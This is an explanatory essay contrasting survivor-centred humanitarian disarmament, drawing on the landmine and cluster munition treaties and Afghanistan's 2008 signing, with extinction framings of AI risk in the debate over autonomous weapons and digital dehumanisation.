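# Named Victims or All Humanity: Humanitarian Disarmament and Extinction Warnings about AI

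## What is humanitarian disarmament, and what is an extinction framing?

Humanitarian disarmament is an approach to weapons law that aims to prevent and remedy human suffering and gives affected people a part in making the rules. It took shape in the 1990s, when campaigners and sympathetic governments set out to ban antipersonnel landmines, and it has since led to treaties against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Its advocates typically make victim-centred arguments, which base the case for a ban on the injuries and testimony of identifiable people.

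Many warnings about artificial intelligence instead use an extinction framing, which presents AI as a danger to the survival of the human species. Nobody has yet suffered that harm, and it would fall on everyone, so there is no particular group of victims to bring before a conference.

Veterans of the landmine campaign and researchers who fear human extinction often want similar limits on military AI. Critics object that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom armies and police already target using AI. Many of these people, they say, live in the Global South, a loose name for the formerly colonised and poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. Defenders of the extinction framing reply that warning of a threat to everyone brings in allies whom victims' testimony does not reach.

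### People before states

The standard account of humanitarian disarmament comes from Bonnie Docherty, a Harvard lecturer and Human Rights Watch researcher who took part in the cluster munition negotiations. Docherty calls the approach "people-centred in its purpose, process, and provisions".

*Humanitarian Disarmament* (Docherty, Pytlak and colleagues, 2023) describes the purpose of humanitarian disarmament as protecting the security and well-being of people rather than of states. Survivors, civil society groups and international organisations take part alongside governments. Survivors' personal stories make an abstract subject concrete, but survivors also lobby for particular rules because they know what injured people need. States promise not to use, make, transfer or stockpile the weapon, to clear what earlier wars left in the ground, and to assist the people the weapon has hurt.

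Cold War arms control had different aims: to avoid a war that neither side wanted, reduce the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limit the violence if war came anyway. Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, traces these aims to a 1961 book by the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. According to *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), strategists of the period warned that a step which seems rational to a superpower protecting itself can give its rival an incentive to enter an arms race, or to make a move in a crisis that ends in nuclear war. An agreement helps if it removes those incentives. Success would mean fewer deaths, so the tradition was not indifferent to suffering, but it focused on states and had no role for survivors.

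Docherty (2013), in *Ending Civilian Suffering*, sorts modern weapons treaties by this distinction. The conventions on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) are "security disarmament" because, although they contain absolute bans, states agreed to them mainly to remove threats to one another. The landmine and cluster munition treaties are humanitarian disarmament. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, falls between the two. Its official documents refer to balancing military and humanitarian considerations, and Docherty describes how major military powers used the consensus rule to block outright bans on landmines and other weapons there.

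Participants in the campaigns wrote most of these definitions, and the categories make the newest treaties look good. Docherty concedes that the lines between the categories blur, but the treaty texts show a real difference in purpose.

### Autonomous weapons

States have also discussed autonomous weapons at the CCW since 2014. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (Human Rights Watch, 2025) describes how a person switches the system on, software compares data from cameras, radar or heat sensors with a description of a target, and the system fires when it finds a match, without anyone's approval. Some weapons, including the missile defence systems Iron Dome and Phalanx, have worked partly this way for years, though within narrow limits of place, time and type of target. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty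 to ban systems that operate without meaningful human control and systems that target people, and to regulate the rest.

Targeting decision support differs from autonomous weapons in that the software proposes or ranks targets while a person formally decides on the attack. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), an International Human Rights Clinic guide based on interviews with fourteen campaigners, lists the AI decision support that Israel has used in Gaza among present dangers, and treats the civilian casualties as a warning of autonomous weapons to come. The difference matters for any argument based on victims, because a treaty confined to autonomous weapons might not cover the software involved in those casualties.

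Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations that launched its campaign in 2013, uses the term "digital dehumanisation" to cover both kinds of system. It means reducing people to data that is then used to make decisions that harm them. On that view, the wrong begins when a machine treats a person as a pattern of heat or movement, whether or not an officer later presses a button.

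The diplomacy has moved slowly. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), CCW members agreed on 21 November 2026 to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules.

### Existential risk and the statement of May 2023

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be among the worst events in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. A permanent worldwide tyranny might count even if nobody died when it was established.

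Extinction framing is a narrower idea because it concerns how people present the risks of AI, not what they believe about them. A researcher who thinks AI could end the human species may still argue for a weapons treaty by describing a family killed by a drone, and a politician may invoke extinction without a settled view of how likely it is.

The best-known example is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a US research and advocacy organisation, published in May 2023. Its signatories hold that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to entire societies. They include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief.

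The sentence is deliberately brief and does not specify a weapon, mechanism, victim or policy. In a preface, the Center explains that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that it wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts shared the concern. The preface also acknowledges a "broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI", but that phrase is not in the sentence people signed. The Center sorts the signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", so the statement's authority rests on expertise and prominence rather than on testimony about harm.

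### Two senses of "humanity"

Both camps say they are defending humanity, but they often mean different things by the word. *Deciding what is humane*, a chapter on the concept in international law, distinguishes the two meanings. Humanity can mean humankind, which might die out, or a standard of conduct, the humane treatment owed to each person. A machine that kills one farmer because his outline matches a stored profile may violate that standard without endangering the species.

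In the preamble to the Chemical Weapons Convention, states say they are determined to exclude the use of chemical weapons "for the sake of all mankind". Docherty reads this phrase as concern for humanity in the abstract, which leaves the suffering of individual victims unaddressed. The Mine Ban Treaty, by contrast, opens by describing mines that "kill or maim hundreds of people every week".

"Humanity" means humane treatment in the Martens Clause, the provision that campaigners against autonomous weapons cite most often on this point. The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 to break a deadlock over the rights of people under occupation. Under its modern wording, from 1977, civilians and combatants whom no treaty covers are still protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The International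 Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards the clause as customary law, which does not depend on any one treaty.

It is less clear how much the clause forbids. On a narrow reading, it only restates that conduct is not lawful just because no treaty prohibits it. Some lawyers hold that a weapon which offends humanity or public conscience is unlawful for that reason alone. The jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle position and used the clause as a guide for interpreting doubtful rules. Human Rights Watch set out these readings in *Heed the Call* (2018). It takes the principles of humanity to require humane treatment and respect for life and dignity, and argues that a machine without compassion or judgment could not meet either requirement.

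The same study describes the preventive ban on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted in 1995, before there were any victims to speak for it. The Red Cross had shown photographs of soldiers blinded by poison gas in the First World War to help people imagine the injury. A humanitarian campaign can evidently argue about future harm, but this one did so by using victims of another weapon as examples.

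Stop Killer Robots uses the slogan "Less autonomy. More humanity.", in which "humanity" must mean humane conduct rather than the human species. The coalition also speaks of protecting "our shared humanity for the future", which comes closer to meaning the species. Campaigners mix the humanitarian and extinction framings in their arguments as well as their slogans. ABC News reported in November 2026 that Pope Leo XIV and many humanitarian groups had framed autonomous weapons as an existential debate. At the same talks, Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which is better known for warning of extinction, complained that "these weapons enable atrocities".

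Both senses can be used to exclude people. The German legal theorist Carl Schmitt argued that a state which claims to fight for humanity casts its enemy out of the human group. The humane standard has also excluded people, since the Martens Clause of 1899 drew its customs from "civilized nations", a phrase missing from the 1977 text. *Deciding what is humane* argues that today, because nobody has fixed what humane treatment requires, the institutions that interpret the standard gain power, and the person they protect becomes passive and in need of a mediator. If that is right, humanitarian organisations also risk speaking over victims, and the survivors' part in the process is an attempt to address that risk.

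### The two ways of arguing compared

The table gives each way of arguing in its pure form.

| | Victim-centred argument | Extinction framing |
|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed? | Identifiable people and communities | Everyone, including people not yet born |
| Who speaks? | Survivors, field researchers, aid and rights groups | AI scientists, company heads, public figures |
| When does the harm occur? | In the past and now; for new weapons, soon | In the future, and only once |
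| What counts as evidence? | Testimony, casualty records, weapon remnants | Forecasts, expert judgement, tests of AI systems, comparison with other catastrophes |
| What remedy is sought? | A ban, with clearance and help for victims | Prevention, for example through limits on the most powerful AI |

The last row matters most for law. A treaty written for survivors includes remedies, because there are people to treat and land to clear. After extinction there would be nothing left to remedy, so efforts focus entirely on prevention. The contrast in the row on timing is weaker than it looks. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2018 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, so for years the humanitarian case against them also rested largely on prediction.

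### Three claims in dispute

People who argue about extinction framing tend to conflate three claims. The erasure charge is the moral claim that extinction framing leaves out, outranks or drowns out people who are already being harmed. The distraction claim is the causal claim that it draws concern, money or regulation away from present harm. The strategic claim is about which appeal leads to limits on weapons.

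Each claim needs a different kind of support. The erasure charge requires evidence about who is heard and in what terms, and then an argument about what the speakers owe to those left out. The distraction claim requires comparing actual concern, budgets and laws with what they would have been without the warnings. The strategic claim requires evidence of how governments and publics respond to each appeal, which may vary with the audience.

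If a government holds a summit on human extinction and invites nobody from a town hit by AI-assisted strikes, but increases its aid to that town the same year, the distraction claim fails. The erasure charge may still hold, since it concerns who had a voice. If a diplomat begins every speech with the names of the dead, but spends half of a short negotiating session on the survival of the species and leaves too little time for rules on present weapons, that is distraction, though it would be hard to say that the diplomat has erased anyone. The two claims can still be connected, because the moral complaint would be more serious if extinction warnings did take money from injured people and the speakers could have foreseen it.

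In its guide for campaigners, the International Human Rights Clinic advises that "humanitarian arguments alone may not persuade policymakers and the public", and it notes that five states left the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 and 2026, citing national security. A victim-centred argument can therefore be morally sound and still fail to persuade. The Clinic suggests also appealing to each state's own interests, such as keeping a weapon out of an enemy's hands. The guide offers no support for the idea that extinction warnings would persuade people where appeals to suffering have not.

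The chemical weapons ban complicates the strategic claim. States accepted an absolute prohibition in language about "all mankind", and by Docherty's account their real motive was fear that the weapons would spread to other countries. So states can agree to a ban that doesn't focus on survivors. Docherty finds the Mine Ban Treaty's concern for victims, with its promise of care and rehabilitation, unprecedented in treaties of that kind. Which appeal "wins" therefore depends partly on whether winning means only a prohibition or also help for the people the weapon has already hurt.

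## How did survivors help to ban landmines and cluster munitions?

In 1990 most governments regarded the antipersonnel landmine, a small charge that explodes when someone steps on it, as an ordinary weapon. It was legal, armies used it to protect borders and positions, and few officers doubted its value. In December 1997 governments signed a treaty in Ottawa that banned it outright. Eleven years later, in Oslo, 94 states signed a similar ban on cluster munitions, which are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter dozens or hundreds of smaller explosives. Some of these explosives fail to go off and lie in the ground like mines.

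### From hospital records to photographs

Survivors first became part of the argument as cases in hospital records. Shortly before the landmine campaign began, a researcher for Physicians for Human Rights, a US group, toured government, charity and Red Cross hospitals in Cambodia, went through about two years of surgical records and asked nurses how many wounds came from mines. The researcher said of a colleague on the trip, "Eric, of course, wanted testimony, but I wanted the numbers." The researcher scaled the count up to the whole country and estimated that one Cambodian in every 236 had stepped on a mine and reached a hospital. The estimate was rough because it depended on guesses about hospitals that nobody had visited, and it left out people who died before they reached a surgeon.

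Red Cross doctors Robin Coupland and Adriaan Korver described 754 mine victims at two hospitals and sorted their injuries into three patterns. Victims with the first pattern had stepped on a buried mine and taken the full force of the blast. Those with the second had been hit by fragments while standing farther away, and those with the third had been handling a mine. A later medical paper, *Injury profile suffered by targets of antipersonnel improvised explosive devices*, calls this work an important basis of the campaign.

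The figures showed for the first time how large and widespread the problem was. But they were anonymous, and officials still discussed mines in neutral military language. *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, by the political scientists Rosert and Sauer (2020), describes how photographs of people with missing limbs countered that language and gave the numbers faces and stories. Campaigners put on photo exhibitions and set up the Broken Chair, a huge chair with a shattered leg, in front of the UN in Geneva. They also described how, after an explosion, farmers cannot use their fields, families pay for years of care and survivors struggle to earn a living.

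American campaigners collected petition signatures, bought newspaper advertisements and sent a "Ban Bus" from California to Ottawa. *A Campaign to Sweep Away Danger*, a report from those weeks in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, presents mine victims who gave talks as the most persuasive advocates. This is a journalist's impression rather than a measurement, but it matches how the campaign chose to direct its effort.

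### Making governments defend the weapon

The campaigners tried to make governments prove that they needed the weapons, although usually those who want a ban have to prove that a weapon is unlawful or unnecessary. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which six organisations founded in 1992, published lists praising governments that supported a ban and shaming those that resisted it. Studies found that mines had little offensive value and hardly affected who won a war. Defence ministries that wanted to keep mines now had to explain how their military value could justify the injuries in the photographs.

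*Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009), a detailed history, makes the same reversal easier to follow for cluster munitions. Borrie, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, interviewed more than ninety people, from survivors to soldiers. Borrie was also close to the process, and the Norwegian government, which led it, paid for the book.

In February 2007, in Oslo, 46 governments promised to ban, by the end of 2008, cluster munitions that "cause unacceptable harm to civilians", but they did not specify which ones did. European members of NATO expected to scrap old stock and keep newer models that were supposed to destroy themselves if they failed to explode. Britain coined the term "dumb cluster munitions" for the ones it was willing to give up. Within a year, Borrie writes, the burden of proof had shifted to states that wanted exceptions. Many governments from the developing world had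 joined the talks, and they cared more about what the weapon did to civilians than about its military usefulness.

Negotiators later rejected the idea of permitting any cluster munition with a low enough failure rate. Human Rights Watch and Landmine Action's *Banning Cluster Munitions* (2009) gives two of their reasons. The weapons failed more often in combat than manufacturers and armies claimed, and even a perfectly reliable cluster bomb hits everyone within a wide area when it lands.

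### Leaving the consensus forum

Campaigners also needed a forum in which a few opponents could not block the majority. The CCW made decisions by consensus. At its review conference on mines in 1995 and 1996, member states restricted some mines and distinguished between "dumb" and "smart" ones. Campaigners could attend and speak at sessions of the main conference only as accredited members of a government's delegation.

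Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then launched separate talks, known as the Ottawa Process. Their rules allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, and only states that openly supported a ban had full voting rights. China, India and Russia stayed away. The United States took part and tried to weaken the text, but it had no veto. The treaty was ready after fourteen months.

Norway followed this model in the Oslo Process on cluster munitions, with conferences in Lima, Vienna and Wellington and a special meeting in Belgrade for affected countries. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin, according to Human Rights Watch and Landmine Action. Meanwhile, the CCW continued talks on a weaker agreement. In a confidential cable, *Demarche to Afghanistan On Cluster Munitions* (2008), the US State Department complained that 25 of the new treaty's strongest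 supporters blocked that agreement in November 2008. Humanitarian states can evidently use consensus rules to their advantage, as military powers do, once they have a better treaty elsewhere.

### Survivors as campaigners

Jerry White and Ken Rutherford, two Americans who had lost legs to mines, founded the Landmine Survivors Network in the mid-1990s. They pressed negotiators to include help for the injured in the mine treaty, and in August 1997 they travelled through Bosnia with Diana, Princess of Wales. That December, Tun Channareth, a Cambodian who lost both legs to a mine while serving as a soldier, accepted the Nobel Peace Prize on behalf of the landmine campaign. He was still at work in 2011, when he attended a meeting in Beirut on cluster munitions, a different weapon from the one that had injured him, according to the Jesuit Refugee Service's *JRS Celebrates Afghanistan signing the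 Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2011).

In the campaign against cluster munitions, the Belgian branch of the charity Handicap International formed a group of survivors called the Ban Advocates. Its members came from several affected countries and spoke directly to diplomats. At the signing conference in Oslo, the Serbian survivor Branislav Kapetanović and the Ugandan mine survivor Margaret Arach Orech addressed the delegates alongside the campaign's leaders.

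### How Afghanistan came to sign

One of the Ban Advocates was Soraj Ghulam Habib, from the Afghan city of Herat. When he was about ten, he stepped on an unexploded piece of a cluster bomb and lost both legs. Between October 2001 and early 2002, US aircraft had dropped 1,228 cluster bombs, containing 248,056 bomblets, on Afghanistan.

In February 2008 Habib spoke at the opening of the Wellington conference. The Afghan delegation urged other states to listen to him and argued that there was no such thing as a "good" cluster munition. But the Afghan government did not endorse the declaration that would have committed it to the final negotiations in Dublin, and it sent nobody there, even as an observer. The United States had been lobbying against the treaty. According to the US State Department cable, President Hamid Karzai and Foreign Minister Rangin Dadfar Spanta had assured the US ambassador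 that February that Afghanistan would not join.

Habib, by then seventeen, went to Oslo for the signing in December. The night before the ceremony, he and other Afghan campaigners met Jawed Ludin, Afghanistan's ambassador to the Scandinavian countries, and pressed him to revisit the decision. "I explained to the ambassador my situation," Habib told Mellgren of the Associated Press, in *92 nations sign cluster bomb ban*. He added that the Afghan people wanted a ban and that the ambassador had then called Karzai. According to the Cluster Munition Coalition's press release *Historic treaty bans cluster bombs and stigmatizes use* (2008), the campaigners lobbied "through the night".

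On the afternoon of 3 December, Ludin told the conference that Karzai's authorisation had arrived within the past two hours, and called the decision "above all, a tribute to the victims". According to the Cluster Munition Coalition's summary of the day, *Convention on Cluster Munitions Signing Conference* (2008), the Afghan delegation also thanked the campaigners Soraj, Suleiman and Firoz by name.

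Campaigners had an obvious interest in telling the story this way, so accounts from outside the campaign matter more. Ludin gave the New York Times the same explanation, crediting human rights organisations and victims, including Habib (Gibbs and Semple, 2008, *Afghanistan Signs Cluster Bomb Treaty*). The US cable is particularly valuable because US officials were trying to contain the damage and had no reason to flatter anyone. It confirms that Karzai decided at the last moment, overruled Spanta and did not consult the United States. It adds that even supporters who had been lobbying in Kabul for some time knew nothing until 3 December, and that parts of the Afghan foreign ministry still seemed unaware a week later. This fits a quick decision by the president after a call from Oslo. However, the cable does not mention Habib, and none of these accounts gives Karzai's own reasons.

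The reversal also had other causes. Ludin told Gibbs and Semple that Article 21 of the treaty had made it possible. That article lets member states take part in military operations with countries that have not joined. For two years the Afghan government had feared that the treaty would hamper its war against insurgents, and Article 21 largely addressed that concern. Karzai had also begun to criticise American air strikes in public, and the reporters saw the signature as a sign of growing independence from Washington.

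Afghanistan gave up little military capability by signing. It was not known to have any cluster munitions, and NATO had stopped using them there in 2007. The Americans argued in the cable that Article 21 would still allow them to store and use the weapons on Afghan soil.

Most plausibly, these conditions made a signature possible and the survivors brought it about that week. The treaty stayed open for signature in New York afterwards, so without the survivors Afghanistan might have signed later, or it might never have signed. Human Rights Watch (2011) reported that Afghanistan went on to ratify the treaty that year despite continued American opposition.

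### What survivors gained in law

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 only loosely obliges states to help people injured by mines. Article 6 requires each member state "in a position to do so" to provide assistance for their care, rehabilitation and return to social and economic life. The duty appears among the rules on international cooperation, and a poor country with thousands of survivors can say that it is in no position to help. The treaty does not define a mine victim or require governments to ask survivors what they need.

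Article 5 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions is much more demanding. The state where the victims live must provide medical care, rehabilitation, psychological support and opportunities to take part in social and economic life. It must collect data on victims, assess their needs, draw up a national plan with a budget and a timetable, and name an office to coordinate the work. It must also "closely consult with and actively involve" victims and their organisations. Other states that are able to help must do so.

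Article 2 defines victims unusually broadly. The definition covers all people, soldiers as well as civilians, who have been killed by cluster munitions or have suffered physical or psychological injury, economic loss, social marginalisation or a substantial loss of their rights because of them. It also includes affected families and communities. If a bomblet kills a farmer, the widow who loses the family's income is a victim too, and so are neighbours who can't plant their contaminated fields.

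The preamble, which Human Rights Watch and Landmine Action reproduce, refers to the "inherent dignity" of victims and to the UN's then-new disability rights convention. Article 5 accordingly forbids states from favouring cluster munition victims over people whose injuries or disabilities have other causes. A government that opens a clinic under the treaty, for example, may not turn away someone who lost a leg in a car crash.

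It is hard to say how much of this was due to the survivors. The Oslo declaration of February 2007 already promised "care and rehabilitation to survivors and their communities", and some diplomats, notably Markus Reiterer of Austria, took a special interest in the subject. But survivors were present while negotiators turned that promise into detailed duties, and the clause on consultation gives them a continuing role. The International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard finds that Article 5 has since influenced how people understand similar provisions in other treaties.

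### Who appears in the pictures

Disability-rights advocates have long objected to charity images that invite pity. They argue that these images reduce a person to an injury, treat disability as a tragedy and distract from obstacles that governments could remove, such as buildings without ramps or employers' refusal to hire disabled people. Parts of the landmine campaign are open to this criticism. Its economic argument counted survivors among the costs of war, as a burden on their families and hospitals. News reports often had the same slant. The Associated Press story about Habib opens with "An Afghan teenager who lost both legs", although it later credits him with helping to change his government's position.

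Survivors' organisations have mostly responded by taking charge of survivors' role in the campaigns, rather than by asking campaigners to hide the injuries. White and Rutherford chose the word "survivors" for their network, and the name "Ban Advocates" refers to a political demand, not to wounds. Habib told the ambassador about both his own situation and what his country wanted. Article 5's clauses on consultation and equal treatment address much of the disability-rights objection in law. However, they do not settle who chooses which survivors travel and speak, and the organisations that pay for the tickets often make that choice.

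The campaign has also been criticized for presenting civilians as the most likely victims of mines, which it did to show that the weapon could not distinguish them from soldiers. Rosert and Sauer, citing a 1998 study by De Larrinaga and Sjolander, say the campaign did so "despite data to the contrary".

Hospital figures vary with the place and the period. *Landmine injuries at the Emergency Management Center in Erbil, Iraq* covers 285 patients, most of whom came in between 1998 and 2001. Nearly 97 per cent of the patients were civilians, and about a third were eighteen or younger. These figures come from one hospital after the treaty, and a military hospital during heavy fighting would record a very different proportion of civilians. They cannot show that civilians were the majority of victims worldwide when the campaign made that claim.

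The legal argument does not depend on most victims being civilians, because a mine explodes under whoever steps on it. The emotional argument depends more heavily on a civilian majority, because the campaign drew much of its force from injured children and farmers. Some of the best-known survivors did not fit that image. Tun Channareth had been a soldier, and Kapetanović was injured while clearing bomblets for a living. If campaigners did overstate the civilian share, they left injured soldiers out of a story about people whom governments ignore, although the cluster munition treaty later included those soldiers.

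### How much does testimony explain?

The Afghan case suggests that testimony alone was not enough. Habib told his story in Wellington in February 2008 and the Afghan delegation praised him for it, but the government still stayed away from the Dublin negotiations. When Afghanistan signed in December, his story was the same, but the treaty had gained Article 21 and Karzai had fallen out with Washington.

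For landmines, the strongest rival explanation is that armies could manage without them. Horowitz and Macdonald (2017), in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?*, accept that pictures and casualty figures shocked and shamed governments into acting. But they give at least as much weight to the weakness of the opposition to a ban, because by the 1990s newer technology could protect borders and slow down troops just as well, except perhaps on the border between the two Koreas. However, most officers had thought mines indispensable, and the campaign's studies helped to change that view, so the low value armies placed on them was partly a result of the campaign.

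Cluster munitions were a harder case because more governments wanted to keep them. The US cable calls them a vital military capability. Britain, one of the largest users in the previous decade, still signed, although it had about 30 million submunitions to destroy. France, Germany and Japan signed too, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not. The campaign persuaded some states to give up a weapon they had hoped to keep, but not the powers that valued it most or felt least need to please other states.

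Israel's use of cluster munitions in southern Lebanon in 2006 also helped bring about the ban on them, by creating an urgency that years of testimony from Laos and Afghanistan had not. Israel fired up to four million submunitions, which killed or injured more than 200 civilians in the year after the ceasefire. Jody Williams, who shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the landmine campaign, told Gibbs and Semple that without Lebanon "we might not have a cluster treaty today".

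The bans also depended on the governments that ran the talks. Canada led the process on landmines, and Norway led the one on cluster munitions with Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru and the Holy See. UN development staff helped poorer countries to attend. Without these states, survivors would have had no conference to address. The conferences could also adopt a treaty by vote, so a single opponent could not block it.

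Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), in *Targeting Lethal Weapons*, focus entirely on professional campaigners rather than victims. They traced careers and links between organisations, and found that a small group of professionals moved from one weapons campaign to the next and chose causes that suited their expertise. This helps to explain why cluster munitions followed landmines on the agenda and why the two campaigns looked so alike, but it does less to explain why a foreign minister would agree to sign a ban.

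Testimony is also not strictly necessary for a ban, as the prohibition of blinding lasers shows. The record supports a more limited role for survivors. They made it embarrassing to defend mines and cluster munitions, they could sway an official who was already free to say yes, and they helped to turn a prohibition into a treaty that also pays for wheelchairs and clinics. The last effect is the hardest to explain without survivors, because armies had no military reason to want this aid, and a ban that states adopted purely for their own security would not have needed it.

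### The treaties under strain

Five states left the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 and 2026: Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. Lithuania also left the cluster munition treaty, which it had signed in Oslo in 2008. Ukraine suspended its obligations under the mine treaty in July 2025, which the International Human Rights Clinic considers unlawful. Like the five, Ukraine cited national security, and Russia's invasion is the background to all of these decisions.

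Afghanistan made a similar argument in 2008, when Ludin explained that a country at war must treat any disarmament measure with caution. But Afghanistan was giving up a weapon it did not own and its allies had stopped using. The states on Russia's border want to be able to use mines themselves. For them the weapon's military value has risen again, though the injuries mines cause are at least as well known as they were in 1997. This is strong evidence that whether victim-centred arguments succeed depends on how much a government thinks it needs the weapon.

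Many states remain in the treaty despite the withdrawals. According to the Clinic's May 2026 guide, 94 member states have together destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and 32 have finished clearing their land.

Money is a more practical problem. Funding for humanitarian organisations worldwide fell by more than 30 per cent between 2024 and 2025. Alma Taslidžan of Humanity & Inclusion, formerly Handicap International, told the Clinic that after the cuts "we couldn't do research, bring survivors to conferences". Survivors whose travel is funded still face stricter visa rules, especially for the United States, and passes to important meetings have become harder to get.

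The Clinic recommends hybrid meetings, recorded video messages and early notice of negotiations so that affected communities have time to prepare. It also tells campaigners to warn survivors about the risks of speaking, which include threats to their safety and the pain of reliving what happened. Video would preserve part of what survivors contributed to the earlier treaties, since a recording can show the person behind a statistic. But it is a poor substitute for meeting in person. In Oslo in December 2008, a seventeen-year-old from Herat was able to find his ambassador on the evening before the ceremony and ask him to call the president.

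## Who are the victims of autonomous weapons?

A surgeon in Cambodia could tell from a shattered leg that the patient had stepped on a mine. Autonomous weapons kill with ordinary bullets, missiles and explosive charges, so nothing on the body shows that software picked the target.

Rosert and Sauer emphasized this difference in 2020, when they compared the campaigns against landmines, blinding lasers and autonomous weapons. Both want limits on autonomous weapons, and Sauer belongs to a group of scholars that campaigns for such limits. They complained that Stop Killer Robots had copied a strategy that suited other kinds of weapon.

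### A function, not a type of weapon

It is hard to say which objects a ban on autonomous weapons would cover. Mines vary in design, but an inspector can recognise one, count a stockpile and watch soldiers destroy it. Rosert and Sauer describe autonomy, by contrast, as a function that engineers will soon be able to add to almost any weapon, and that can vary by degree and from one task to the next. A drone might wait for its operator to choose a target on one flight and select one automatically on the next, and nobody watching from the ground could tell the flights apart.

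It is also hard to show whom the ban would protect. Campaigners could point to lost limbs from landmines and blindness from lasers, but autonomous weapons cause no typical injury. In 2020 there were no photographs of victims and no casualty figures that showed a crisis. News outlets illustrated their stories with the Terminator, and the victims in the short film *Slaughterbots* were fictional. The name "killer robots" attracted attention, but it made the subject sound like science fiction, which helped opponents of the ban dismiss the talks in Geneva as premature.

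The usual legal arguments for banning a weapon also fit autonomous weapons badly. States banned mines because they cannot distinguish soldiers from farmers, and blinding lasers because they cause unnecessary suffering. Autonomous weapons do not necessarily have either fault, and better software might make them more accurate than weapons under remote control. They violate the principle of meaningful human control, but that principle was not yet binding law.

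On a broad enough definition, autonomous weapons have had victims for more than a century. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case for the Red Cross, reprints an article from The Verge which points out that landmines also attack people without human oversight. The Red Cross describes autonomous weapons as weapons that their surroundings trigger when something matches a general profile of a target, which is close to a description of a pressure plate. But landmine survivors spoke about lost legs and fields they could not farm. Few people would have thought their injuries less terrible if a soldier had pressed a button, so their testimony does little to explain what is wrong with leaving the decision to a machine.

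### Blinding lasers: a ban without victims

The preventive ban on blinding lasers looks like a better precedent, although Rosert and Sauer note that armies had already used some variants on the battlefield.

An earlier attempt failed in the 1970s, when diplomats discussed lasers as one of several "future weapons" and they seemed less urgent than napalm, which had already burned people. Sweden and Switzerland tried again in 1986, this time treating lasers as a separate issue. The Red Cross took up the issue in 1989 and held four expert meetings over the next two years on its technical, medical, psychological and legal aspects.

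These meetings gave governments a detailed account of the injury. A laser could destroy eye tissue in an instant, and no surgery or artificial eye would restore the soldier's sight. Sight supplies 80 to 90 per cent of a person's sensory stimulation, and doctors expected sudden blindness to bring shock, depression and isolation. This evidence was meant to change the minds of officials who had thought blinding was kinder than killing. People could understand the injury without meeting a victim because they already knew what blindness was and feared it.

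The Red Cross relied on persuading governments privately and did little to shame them in public. The United States first opposed a ban, then led the support for one. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of war, while the United States and Britain wanted to prohibit only weapons designed to blind permanently. States adopted the American version in Vienna in October 1995. They have negotiated no other outright ban on a weapon inside the CCW.

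Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons cannot easily repeat this. People can easily imagine being shot or blown up, but the injury is the same when a person controls the weapon. The difference is in what happens inside a computer before the injury. A lack of expertise is not the obstacle either. The CCW held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a formal group, and Rosert and Sauer credit delegates with learning a great deal.

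The laser ban was also narrow. Armies could still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable sensors, so they gave up little that they wanted. But critics of autonomous weapons want to restrict the function that attracts armies. A weapon that chooses its own targets needs fewer staff, keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link and reacts faster than any operator.

### Digital dehumanisation

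Stop Killer Robots has responded by looking for victims outside war, and its term "digital dehumanisation" includes them too. Its web page *Digital Dehumanisation* covers autonomous weapons alongside everyday surveillance through interviews, articles and comics. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International talks about privacy and Ban the Scan, Amnesty's campaign against facial recognition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, contributes an article on robots and surveillance, and Visualizing Palestine discusses Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as possible targets.

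All these systems match data about a person against a stored pattern, and a match may lead to a police stop, a refusal at a border or an air strike. If the software makes more mistakes with some groups, as several facial recognition systems have with darker-skinned people, those groups suffer more wrongful stops and would presumably suffer more wrongful strikes.

People harmed in this way are not necessarily victims of autonomous weapons. Suppose that police arrest a man after software falsely matches him to a suspect. A weapon's software might make the same kind of error about a farmer in a war zone. But officers made this arrest, and the man is alive and can hire a lawyer. He is not a victim of an autonomous weapon, and a treaty on such weapons would not have prevented his arrest and would not compensate him.

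His experience is still relevant evidence. The gas-blinded soldiers in the Red Cross's photographs had the same injury from a different weapon, whereas the arrested man was harmed in a different way by a similar decision. He can describe how software mistook him for someone else and how little his own account counted against the match, neither of which a wound would show. He can't describe an attack, and campaigners would mislead people if they presented him as a casualty of one.

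The connection would be closer if a government used the same database of faces to run its checkpoints and to compile its target lists, because someone detained at a checkpoint would then have encountered part of the weapon itself. Campaigners would need to show in each case that the database was shared.

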